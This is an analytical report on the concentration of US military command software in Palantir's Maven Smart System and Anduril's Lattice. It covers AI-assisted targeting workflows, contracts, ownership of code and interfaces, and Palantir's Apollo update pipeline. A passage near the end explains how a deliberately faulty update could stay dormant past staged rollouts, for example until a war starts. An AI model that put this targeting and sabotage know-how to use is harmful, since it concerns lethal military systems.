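# Concentration of military command software in a few suppliers such as Palantir and Anduril

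## What do Maven Smart System and Lattice do, and who owns them?

Command and control, or C2, is how commanders see the situation, make decisions and give orders to their forces. Until recently, a US headquarters did this with separate computer systems, and staff officers transferred information between them. The US armed forces are now moving this work onto a few command platforms, meaning software that combines sensor data, supports decisions and sends tasks to units or weapons. Palantir, a data-integration company, supplies the software behind the Maven Smart System (MSS), the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform. Anduril, a weapons and software company founded in 2017, makes Lattice, a platform that connects sensors, drones, weapons and operators.

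Both products depend on sensor fusion, which merges data from many sensors into one picture of what is present and where. A radar gives a position and a speed, a camera gives an image, and an intercepted radio signal gives a rough location. A person or a program has to decide whether these readings come from the same object.

After a detection, a unit follows a fixed series of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS, lists these steps. The unit finds possible targets, identifies and locates them, filters them down to those that are lawful and valid, ranks them, assigns them to firing units, and fires. Without a shared platform, people make each handover between steps by hand, which adds delay and chances for error.

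### A target in Maven Smart System

MSS came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by labelling drone imagery. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). "Maven" still covers more than MSS. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, has also produced computer-vision models under the project, and their output feeds into MSS along with much else.

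CSIS describes how the system handles a target in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A computer-vision model scans a live feed from a drone or satellite. When it detects what looks like a missile launcher, for example, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen. After a human analyst reviews and validates the label, the user selects the target and sees which strike assets are nearby. An algorithm recommends and ranks these assets, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the surveillance feeds to check its effects.

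A demonstration shows how the software is meant to be used, which may differ from how a tired targeting cell uses it. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve every target, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax carried as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The workflow fits that claim, and in the version that Probasco studied, strike requests also went up the chain of command for approval. But the humans choose from objects that the software has already marked and ranked. Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which is encouraging but only helps with errors that operators can notice.

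Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform now uses large language models to let analysts question the data in plain language and ask for possible courses of action. In MSS, it first used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove.

### A drone in Lattice

Lattice works closer to the weapon than Maven, and its most immediate task is defence against drones. JIATF-401, a Pentagon-led task force that coordinates counter-drone work across the US government, has chosen Lattice as its common command platform, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Army Enterprise Contract with Anduril Positions Lattice as Core Platform*.

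Suppose a small drone approaches a base. A radar detects it and starts a track, a running record of where it is and where it is heading. A camera on one of Anduril's Sentry towers detects the same drone and starts another track. An operator who saw both tracks would prepare for two drones. Fusion software compares the tracks, identifies them as one object and merges them. The standard in Modern War Institute's *Frontline Fusion* is that two sensors on one drone must produce one track, and that every shooter on the network must receive it in real time.

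Lattice then classifies the object and helps match it to something that can stop it, such as an electronic jammer or Anvil, a small interceptor drone. Anduril makes the towers and Anvil, but Lattice also works with sensors and weapons from other companies, according to Nettlefold's *US Special Ops, Anduril Pioneer New AI-Capable Drone Defense System*. When several drones arrive together, the software works out the best order in which to engage them, which lets one operator handle several threats at once. Army Technology lists this ordering among the features shown in a recent trial.

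The evidence for performance is thin and comes mostly from Anduril. UK Defence Journal's *U.S. Army picks Anduril for next-gen counter-drone system* reports the company's claim that in that trial, at Yuma Proving Grounds, it connected an undisclosed sensor and weapon to Lattice within hours and then made four live intercepts. Four intercepts are little evidence of how the system would perform against a raid by fifty drones. The claim about easy connection has somewhat broader support. Unmanned Airspace's *Sensor integration efforts demonstrated at CENTCOM C-UAS exercise* reports that more than ten teams connected their sensors to one Lattice dashboard at a US Central Command exercise, some in real time, but this account also comes from Anduril.

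### Next Generation Command and Control

Palantir's and Anduril's software are both part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army programme that puts a division's command applications on one shared data layer. The Army's older arrangement grew piecemeal over two decades of war. It comprised 17 programs of record (formally approved acquisition programmes with their own places in the Pentagon budget), and most military functions had a separate system that did not readily share data with the rest, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army’s next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025).

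The replacement has four layers: transport, infrastructure, data and applications (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Transport is the radios and networks, infrastructure is the computers, and applications are the tools that a soldier opens on a tablet. The common data layer sits between the applications and the layers below. It is the shared software through which applications and sensors exchange data, so whoever runs it is an intermediary between all of them.

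Since June 2026 Anduril has led that layer. It works with Palantir to provide what the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) calls an "edge-to-cloud data mesh", which joins Lattice to Foundry, Palantir's general platform for integrating and organising data. The "edge" is the computing carried in vehicles and command posts near the fighting. The Army does not say exactly where Lattice stops and Foundry starts. Most likely, Lattice moves data among sensors, vehicles and weapons at the front, where connections are intermittent, while Foundry organises and analyses it further back. The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal* (2026) describes Lattice as the distributed layer connecting applications, AI models, sensors and vehicles, which fits this division. A smaller company, Raft, supplies the registries of available data and services and the tools that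 convert data between formats.

Other companies also work on the system. Lockheed Martin leads the full installation at the 25th Infantry Division, as Anduril does at the 4th. In October 2026 the Army chose nine more companies to write applications that will all run on the shared foundation, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

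Anduril claims that more than 2,500 devices ran on the shared architecture during one division exercise, and that artillery fires took 90 per cent less time than with the older systems. At a larger test in the California desert in July 2026, Army leaders called NGC2 a success but conceded that the hardware performed poorly in the heat. According to Anduril, the Army plans to have NGC2 running across I Corps, which commands four Army divisions in the Indo-Pacific, by the end of 2027.

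### Why armed forces want one platform

The case for a single platform starts with the volume of data. US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded so much video that analysts never watched some of it. CSIS reports an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery as of 2022. Software is the only realistic way to do a first pass through that much data.

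The rest of the case for this software is that it connects separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and about 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that taking a target from identification to strike used to require "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. Counter-drone defence has the same problem and less time, because a radar and an interceptor on separate command systems cannot act together before the drone arrives.

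The figure people quote for the staff MSS saves comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020 and used to develop MSS in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revision. Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that with roughly 20 staff the corps had matched the time-critical targeting cell of more than 2,000 used in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US war in Iraq that began in 2003.

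The evidence for this remarkable ratio is weak. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023, but her paper gives no data or footnote for the comparison and does not define the performance that the corps matched. The comparison is also between wartime work and training. The figure of 20 presumably excludes the Palantir engineers who worked alongside the corps in exercises and deployments, and the staff of the 21 or more companies that helped build the system. CSIS repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of what MSS achieves, but adds no independent evidence. MSS plausibly reduces the staff needed, but a hundredfold saving is too uncertain to base policy on.

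In an early Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and the system passed its location to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. The "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps later said that such a pass took under one minute, as Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports. That is a very large gain, but it covers only one part of the kill chain in an exercise, and the figure comes from an officer of the corps that developed the system.

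US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before MSS. These figures count strikes and do not measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

### How widely the forces use MSS

At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS cites this figure from journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since.

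The number of users is much less certain. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon signed a contract in May 2024 to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. The same year, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told a congressional committee that Maven already had "tens of thousands" of users. By May 2025, the reported figure was over 20,000.

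CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users in 2026, a projection from the May 2025 figure that relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. That growth rate fits poorly with Sankar's own testimony, since tens of thousands of users in 2024 should have become far more than 20,000 by the following May. In March 2026, Manson reported that close to 25,000 US personnel were on the system. Allied users and different definitions of a user may explain part of the gap, but the 80,000 is best read as an upper guess. The Marine Corps provides a firmer figure, based on use rather than growth rates. About 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before an August 2026 training summit.

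### Who owns the software, the data and the interfaces

Published accounts contradict each other on who owns the Maven Smart System. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Five days earlier, Terrill (2026) described Maven in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* as "owned by the government but developed by" Palantir. Neither article cites a contract to support its claim about ownership.

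The contract record supports Toh and Mullins on the software. In 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying the purchase of MSS from Palantir without competition. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, reports that the notice concerned proprietary software, and that officials ruled out rival products because they would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations". A $795 million contract change in May 2025 was for MSS "software licenses", according to ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir USG Lands $795M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Software License*. The contract database HigherGov records that a January 2026 order went to Palantir alone on the ground that only one company could supply the product. If the government owned the code, it would not need to license it and could in principle hire someone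 else to maintain it.

Terrill's wording makes sense if it refers to the programme. The government runs and oversees Project Maven, and in March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record by the end of September. Sankar has said that Cukor bought the software under a rule that the supplier keeps the intellectual property in the platform and the customer owns whatever it configures on top. Under that rule, the government owns the Maven-specific logic and Palantir owns the platform it runs on. Sankar is an interested party, but his account is consistent with the licences and with Palantir's own documentation, where CSIS found MSS described as "powered by the Palantir Platform".

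Public contracts paid for the Scarlet Dragon work, mostly through an Army research laboratory. Public money also paid for much of MSS, which was built on software that was already private. But companies told Probasco that they had also spent their own research money, started work before a contract was final, and in some cases taken a loss.

The terms for British government customers that Palantir (2026) filed on the UK's procurement marketplace disclaim any ownership of customer data. Another set of Palantir's terms distinguishes the models, algorithms and code that customers write on top of its products from the products themselves. These are standard terms, and the MSS contract may differ, but they are consistent with Cukor's rule. Owning the data still does not make it easy to switch suppliers. In 2023 the rivals lacked the connections to the data, and every new source that a command links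 to MSS adds to what a successor would have to rebuild.

The military pays for the right to use the software, with limits on who may log in and where. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps' earlier licence for MSS covered only specified commands, and only on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret material. The agreement of October 2026 opened MSS to every command, including the reserves, on any network that a user is authorised to enter. Yet the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) had announced a year earlier that a new licence gave access to all Marines, so either the terms or the rollout turned out narrower than announced. Toh and Mullins argue that a military which rents its software in this way has little capacity to oversee the models and data pipelines behind its decisions. How far it can inspect them under a licence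 depends on the contract.

It is unclear who may change NGC2's interfaces, the published rules by which one program exchanges data with another. The Army wants an open architecture, and Lockheed has promised interfaces that third parties can use, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed to Lead Army NGC2 Prototype Effort*. Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software. Open interfaces let outsiders connect, but they do not settle who may change them. In its June 2026 announcement, the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer but did not name an owner for the layer's code or interfaces. If Anduril can change the interfaces on its own authority, the companies writing applications will have to adapt their software.

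## How concentrated has military command software become?

How concentrated military command software is depends on the measure. Palantir and Anduril receive a very small share of the US defence budget, but data from a large and growing part of the force now passes through their software. How easily the military could replace either company is a separate question, since a product's price doesn't determine how hard it is to remove.

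### Contract ceilings and actual orders

Most headline figures about the two companies are contract ceilings, which limit how much the government may order but don't commit it to spending anything. In March 2026 the US Army gave Anduril a contract with a ceiling of $20 billion over ten years. The U.S. Army (2026) called this sum the "maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president, told reporters the contract had "no money attached to it", according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order*. He described it as an ordering guide from which any federal buyer can choose Anduril's products.

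The first order, worth $87 million, followed within days. It was for Lattice as the command software for JIATF-401, the counter-drone task force, and amounted to about 0.4 per cent of the $20 billion.

That percentage does not predict total spending, because a first order is bound to be small beside a ten-year ceiling. Other contracts have started much closer to their ceilings. The first production contract for MSS, in May 2024, had a ceiling of $480 million and an initial order of $153 million, or 32 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon raised that ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that Anduril's latest NGC2 contract could reach $1.8 billion over five years, but its base period is worth $162.8 million, or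 9 per cent of that.

| Date | Event | Ceiling | Order or other sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Palantir wins the first MSS production contract | $480 million | $153 million first order |
| March 2025 | NATO acquires a version of MSS | – | – |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the MSS ceiling | Nearly $1.3 billion, to 2029 | – |
| August 2025 | Palantir's Army agreement merges about 75 contracts | $10 billion over ten years | – |
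| 9 March 2026 | Deputy Secretary Feinberg orders that MSS become a program of record by the end of September | – | – |
| 13 March 2026 | Anduril's Army contract merges more than 120 purchases | $20 billion over ten years | – |
| 16 March 2026 | Anduril announces the first order under that contract | – | $87 million |
| June 2026 | The Army chooses Anduril to lead the NGC2 common data layer | – | – |
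| 1 September 2026 | The Army orders eight TITAN ground stations | – | $192 million (Palantir $127 million, Anduril $65 million) |
| 30 September 2026 | Anduril wins the contract to extend NGC2, which it announces in October | $1.8 billion over five years | $162.8 million base period |
| 1 October 2026 | A new licence opens MSS to the whole Marine Corps | – | – |
| December 2026 | Poland's deal with Palantir becomes public | – | $300 million |

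Adding up the ceilings would overstate the total because some overlap. For example, the June choice of Lattice falls under the $20 billion contract. Palantir's agreement mostly combined work the company already had, according to *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026). Even if the Army spent every dollar under both large agreements, the cost would average $3 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon requested for 2027.

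The counts of merged contracts are also inconsistent. Breaking Defense reports that the Army's 14 enterprise agreements replaced 118 contracts, yet Anduril's agreement alone replaced more than 120 purchases and Palantir's about 75. The Army probably counted whole contracts for the total and individual purchases for the two companies.

### What the 2027 budget request covers

In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asks Congress for $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related system that links battlefield intelligence to weapons. According to ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*, the money would cover five years.

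The budget documents contradict this. The overview labels some items as multi-year, such as $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, but not the MSS item. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) found in the detailed budget papers that the programme which pays for MSS would receive more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. The $2.3 billion is therefore for one year, and the programme's five-year plan comes to at least $9.6 billion.

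The Pentagon planned to spend $103 million on the same programme in 2025 and $240 million in 2026, so the new request is more than eight times the 2026 figure. Over $1.5 billion of the request would go towards widening access to MSS, and that amount alone exceeds the ceiling of the entire MSS contract through 2029. If Congress agrees, the Pentagon will have to raise that ceiling again or buy through the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir. The Army agreement seems more likely, because Feinberg's March memo put the Army in charge of future contracts with the company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

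Palantir would not receive all of this money, because the programme also pays for cloud computing and for other companies to write applications that run on MSS.

The prime contractors, which hold the main contracts for ships, aircraft and other weapons, still receive far more money. The same budget request includes $102.2 billion for air power, including Lockheed Martin's F-35 and Boeing's F-47, and $87.2 billion for sea power. The air-power request is 44 times the request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network. NGC2 and the replacement of older network equipment account for $3.7 billion of the Army's $252.8 billion request, or 1.5 per cent, according to Janes. In dollar terms, command software is a minor purchase and its suppliers are minor contractors, although Palantir's share is growing fast.

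### Whether MSS became a program of record

Program-of-record status would give MSS more protection in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan than an experimental project has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Feinberg gave this as his reason for the change, writing in a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that the new status "will provide the stable funding and resourcing necessary" for the system. He also used the memo to move oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office.

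It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, which DefenseScoop (2026) called ambitious. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change in status as something Feinberg had ordered. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, covered the system's growth three weeks after the deadline but did not report a change in status.

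The delay, if there was one, may reflect a larger plan. Earlier in 2026, Pentagon leaders floated creating one office to combine MSS with the Edge Data Mesh, another of the digital office's command systems, in a new platform and program of record. This would concentrate the software further. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the proposal in August, along with the appointment of a new director for MSS.

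Program-of-record status matters less for the Maven Smart System (MSS) than the budget behind it. Officials already justify the 2027 budget increase as the cost of turning joint command software into a program of record. If Congress funds the plan through 2031, MSS will have the stable money that the status was supposed to bring, regardless of when it formally becomes a program of record.

### Where the software sits in the flow of data

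Spending is a poor guide to the importance of command software, because a data layer costs far less than the aircraft and artillery that rely on it for their targets.

Concentration is close to complete in the joint headquarters that run American operations, where every combatant command uses MSS. Feinberg's memo made it central to the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, although experts told DefenseScoop that the full implications were unclear (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that MSS helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

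According to Harper, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people were using the system, up from about 50,000 in January. The September figure is higher than the 80,000 that CSIS projected, and both are hard to reconcile with the 25,000 that Manson reported in March. Mazol may have counted everyone with an account. Still, his count is the most recent official one, and it makes the CSIS projection look more plausible than the earlier figures did.

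The Army began with two competing data layers. Anduril developed one with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin developed the other with the 25th in Hawaii. The 4th tested its version at an exercise in Colorado in May 2026, and the 25th took its own to the Balikatan exercise in the Philippines. In June the Army picked Anduril to lead the common data layer for both divisions, as DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports.

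Army officials and the companies describe the two efforts as complementary. Lawrence's account, that Anduril beat Lockheed, fits the outcome better. Lockheed still leads the installation at the 25th and adapts applications, algorithms and hardware to the division's needs, but it now has to help install Anduril's data layer underneath them. The layer is also spreading to larger formations. The new contract extends it to I Corps in the Pacific, and III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the basic layers of NGC2 in September.

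Lattice has a similar position in counter-drone defence, where JIATF-401 chose it for civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. Palantir and Anduril also work together on TITAN, a ground station that collects data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors and turns it into targeting information. The Army ordered eight stations in September and is keeping nine prototypes in use. Palantir leads production and supplies the software, while Anduril provides hardware. L3Harris and Sierra Nevada, both established defence companies, contribute to Palantir's part of the project, according to *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (Smith, 2026). In older programmes, the software company more often worked under the hardware company.

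### What other companies still control

Other companies supply some of the most important command systems. Lockheed Martin makes Aegis, which controls air and missile defence on US Navy destroyers. Northrop Grumman makes the Integrated Battle Command System, which links the Army's air-defence radars to its missile launchers. In a war with a major power, these systems would matter at least as much as anything Lattice now connects.

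NGC2 is still at an early stage. The 2027 request would fund the full system for two divisions, according to ExecutiveGov. At the July 2026 test in the Mojave Desert, soldiers were dealing with new drones that nobody had yet connected to NGC2.

Many companies also build on the shared software. In the 4th Infantry Division's May exercise, NGC2 hosted 40 applications and ran on more than 160 computers close to the front. Ceder (2026) reports in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* that Palantir, Raft and Striveworks, an AI company, helped Anduril build NGC2's foundation.

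This is real competition, but only among applications. Forty applications that exchange data through one layer all depend on that layer, and each new one adds to the work of changing it. Similarly, thousands of companies sell mobile phone applications, but nearly all of those applications need an operating system controlled by one of two companies. The number of application makers therefore measures how open the platform is to outsiders, which is valuable, but not how much the Army depends on whoever runs the platform.

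### How hard the software would be to replace

The 25th Infantry Division provides a small test of how hard it is to change a data layer. In June 2026 Zach Kramer, who leads Anduril's mission-command work, said that the company had begun installing its layer at the division and hoped to finish by the end of the year, "if not sooner". A switch in about six months would be encouraging for anyone worried about dependence on one supplier, but this was Anduril's own forecast. This switch should also be easier than replacing an entrenched supplier during a dispute, because it involved a prototype that was about a year old and the outgoing supplier had agreed to help.

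MSS would be harder to replace, partly because a successor would have to take over so much work. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Once a headquarters has switched off its old systems and stopped training people on them, it has little to fall back on. MSS is also spreading beyond targeting into logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application.

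Pentagon ownership of the interfaces could make the change easier. Vincent reports that the Marine Corps message on the October licence describes MSS as "government-owned, contractor-operated" and says the Pentagon owns its data and interfaces. Terrill's statement that the government owns the system probably comes from the same message. The message is an instruction about user accounts, so it is weak evidence of who owns the code, and the licences are better evidence that Palantir does. But if the Pentagon owns the interfaces, a rival could connect to the existing data sources without Palantir's permission. That would remove part of the obstacle that led officials to rule out other products in 2023.

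Large agreements also encourage the government to stay with the same company. Anduril's contract gives the government further discounts as its annual spending with Anduril rises. Steckman expects a push to bring other federal spending under the contract, which would increase those discounts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities*. An office that chooses a rival's product loses the discount and has to negotiate its own terms, which takes weeks.

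The Army says the contract will not replace competition on future programmes. It kept to this in the most important case so far, choosing the NGC2 data layer after nearly a year of parallel trials. Keeping to it will be harder once that layer is running across several corps and the Army has to decide whether to pay for a competitor again.

### Why officials want one common system

Officials have chosen this concentration deliberately, and some of their reasons are good. Brigadier General Matt Ross, director of JIATF-401, said the task force's testing had shown the need for a common command system against drones, and a visit to Ukraine had confirmed it. In the first days of the war with Iran, Tehran launched more than 2,000 drones at targets in the Middle East, and one attack killed six American troops in Kuwait. Lawmakers cited two incidents in Texas that briefly closed airspace in February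 2026 as evidence that agencies needed to coordinate better.

For the larger headquarters, Pentagon officials want to bring command software "onto a single pane of glass", meaning one display instead of many. They argue in the budget papers that this will simplify buying, set strict standards for testing and make it clear who is accountable for performance. The testing argument has merit, because a team can examine one platform more thoroughly than ten, provided that somebody funds the team and lets it delay a release.

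The Army also expects to save money. Its contract with Anduril removes the fees that other companies used to add when they resold Anduril's products under their own contracts. The Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, said enterprise contracts could save taxpayers billions, though this is still a projection.

These arguments support a shared picture of the battlefield more strongly than a single company's product. A common technical standard could, in principle, let an Anduril radar track reach a Northrop Grumman launcher without either company running everything in between. But the Army spent two decades with 17 command systems that shared data badly, which helps explain why officials preferred a working product to a standard that separate suppliers might be slow to adopt.

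### Allied purchases

The same software is spreading among American allies. NATO acquired its version of MSS in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Poland's $300 million deal brings Palantir into every branch of its armed forces, despite a growing push in Europe for independence from American military technology. The deal is worth nearly twice as much as the first American order for MSS, although the two may cover different things.

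Other countries have built their own systems. Ukraine received target coordinates from MSS in 2022, but its forces also use Delta, a battlefield-awareness system developed in Ukraine. France commissioned Artemis.IA, a military data-analysis platform, from a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos. Countries that do this pay to repeat development that others have already done, and they have to work harder to exchange data with American forces. But they would still have a working system if Palantir's software had a fault.

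### The mergers after the Cold War

The American defence industry has already been through one major consolidation. After the Cold War, the Pentagon's budget shrank and its leaders encouraged suppliers to merge. A Pentagon review, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), counted 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors in the 1990s and five when it was published. Over the same period, the number of makers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, of fixed-wing aircraft from eight to three, and of satellites from eight to four.

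The number of sellers in command software is therefore not unusual. Secretary Pete Hegseth has criticised the "prime contractor-dominated, low-competition defense industrial base" that these mergers left behind, and he wants newer suppliers to compete with the old ones. Palantir and Anduril add competition to the defence market as a whole, but they are becoming the dominant suppliers of command software.

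The merged companies still sold mostly separate products. The Pentagon could buy a fighter from Lockheed Martin and a tanker from Boeing, and neither aircraft needed the other company's code to fly. A common data layer, by contrast, is useful because everything connects to it, so as it succeeds, more of the force depends on the same software.

The Army can reverse a choice of software more easily than it could undo a merger. When companies disappeared in the mergers of the 1990s, so did their separate factories and design teams. Lockheed Martin lost the contest for the NGC2 data layer, but it still exists and works with the 25th Infantry Division. The Army can reopen that contest as long as Lockheed or another company keeps engineers who can build such a layer. For now, Lockheed says only that it "will continue to evaluate other opportunities within the NGC2 ecosystem".

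## How does an update reach a fielded system, and who checks it?

Suppliers change command software continually, so a test of today's version is weak evidence of how next month's will perform. Safety depends on how each new version reaches soldiers' computers and who can block it before it gets there.

Palantir delivers its software through Apollo, which it also offers to other organisations. According to Palantir's *Introduction* to Apollo, the company uses it to upgrade, monitor and manage every instance of its product, which would include the software underlying the Maven Smart System (MSS). The manuals explain in detail what Apollo can do, but they don't show how the Pentagon's installations use it, because administrators can change many of the settings.

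In a white paper, Palantir (2025) claims that Apollo serves more than 700 environments and upgrades more than 70,000 installed components a day. An environment is a separately managed group of computers, such as a data centre or a classified network. Palantir notes on the paper's pages that any data in it is "notional", so these figures are a rough guide at best.

### From a code change to an installed version

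Suppose a Palantir engineer rewrites the code that ranks strike assets by their time to the target. Once the engineer merges the change into the main code, the company's build system produces an installable package and puts it in a store. The build system also sends Apollo's catalogue a description of the new version, including its number, the package's location and the other products it needs. The catalogue holds only these descriptions, not the packages.

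The new version then enters one or more release channels, the streams of versions to which installations subscribe. Apollo has three default channels, for development versions, release candidates and finished releases. A version with an ordinary release number enters all three as soon as the company publishes it, according to Palantir's *Release Channels*. An installation subscribed to any of them could receive the change almost at once. A cautious operator would choose a later channel, such as "stable", which a version reaches only by promotion.

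Promotion can depend on a trial on canary installations, a small group that gets the version first. By default, Apollo requires these installations to be healthy 95 per cent of the time and treats 5 per cent of the time in an error state as a failure, according to Palantir's *Configure a Release promotion pipeline*. The developers choose the length of the trial, up to 13 days, not counting weekends. They can instead base promotion on time alone, with a wait of zero seconds to 31 days. Apollo automatically promotes a version that meets the conditions.

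"Healthy" means that the program is running without reporting errors. If the engineer's change made MSS rank the wrong launcher first, but the program ran smoothly, the canary trial would not catch the mistake. Someone would have to test the rankings before release or notice the mistake in use. Palantir may do that testing well, but Apollo's health checks do not replace it. Some products report no health information, so Apollo checks only that they are running. Palantir warns that the promotion of such a product can succeed or remain under evaluation, but can never fail.

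Next comes the hub, the central server that keeps track of every installation. It compares the version each one is running with the newest version on its channel, and prepares a plan, an instruction to make one change. It holds the plan until a set of constraints allows it. Palantir's *Plans and Constraints* lists the main ones:

- The time must fall within a maintenance window, a period in which changes are acceptable.
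- Other products must be running compatible versions.
- No suppression window, a period in which an operator or Apollo itself has blocked changes, may be in force.
- The package must be available in the store.

Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to require a version to pass a security scan before it is installed, according to Palantir's *What's new* (2026). Apollo could already withdraw a version that failed a scan, but it apparently had no rule making upgrades wait for the result.

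Small programs called agents in each environment regularly check the hub for new plans, carry them out and report back. Where possible, an agent starts the new version beside the old one and moves users across gradually. If the upgrade fails, Apollo blocks further changes to that component and allows a return to the earlier version. If too many components fail, it blocks changes to the whole environment. These are sensible protections against an ordinary bad upgrade because they stop a fault from spreading while engineers investigate.

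If the administrators have set everything to run automatically, no one has to decide anything between the merge and the installation. Palantir (2023) reports an average of 3.5 minutes to patch, update or change a service. That average must either leave out the canary trial or include many changes that skip a long trial.

Palantir had sold careful staging for years, but until 21 May 2026, updates to modules bypassed the stages. A module is a group of products that Apollo installs together, along with their configuration. A module update went instantly to every environment that used the module, "with no clear path for mitigation if something went wrong", as Palantir put it when announcing the fix. Palantir deserves credit for publishing the weakness. Module updates now pass through release channels, but only on a timer. Canary trials for them are still in development, and Apollo does not automatically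 return a module to an earlier version after a recall.

### How far a fault spreads through 1,000 nodes

Staging an update can limit how many installations a fault reaches. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 nodes, or separate installations, and the supplier updates 1 per cent of them on day 0, 10 per cent by day 7 and all of them on day 14. Assume that someone recognises a fault as soon as it appears and stops the roll-out at once.

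| Days from installation until the fault shows | Nodes running the faulty version |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 | 10 |
| 7 to 13 | 100 |
| 14 or more | 1,000 |

A fault that appears within five days reaches only 10 nodes, instead of the 1,000 that a simultaneous update would reach, but one that stays dormant for two weeks reaches them all. Longer stages would help catch slow faults such as a gradual memory leak, but they cannot reliably stop a deliberate one. An attacker who knows the schedule can write code that waits for a date after the last stage, or for an event that won't occur during the trial, such as the start of a war.

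Palantir sends updates first to internal installations and later to "more conservative, mission-critical environments". This order protects the most important users from ordinary crashes. But a company's own offices don't have jammed radios or hostile drones, so the early stages would miss a fault that depends on battlefield conditions.

Staging also delays security patches. Of the 1,000 nodes, 990 wait at least a week and 900 of those wait two weeks, while an attacker may already know about the vulnerability. Suppliers therefore keep a faster route for emergencies.

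### Recall

A recall withdraws a software version and moves installations to another one. Developers and administrators can issue recalls, and Apollo can issue one automatically when a version looks unhealthy or fails a security scan. Palantir advertises that Apollo can then "force the upgrade or downgrade to a known good version across all environments".

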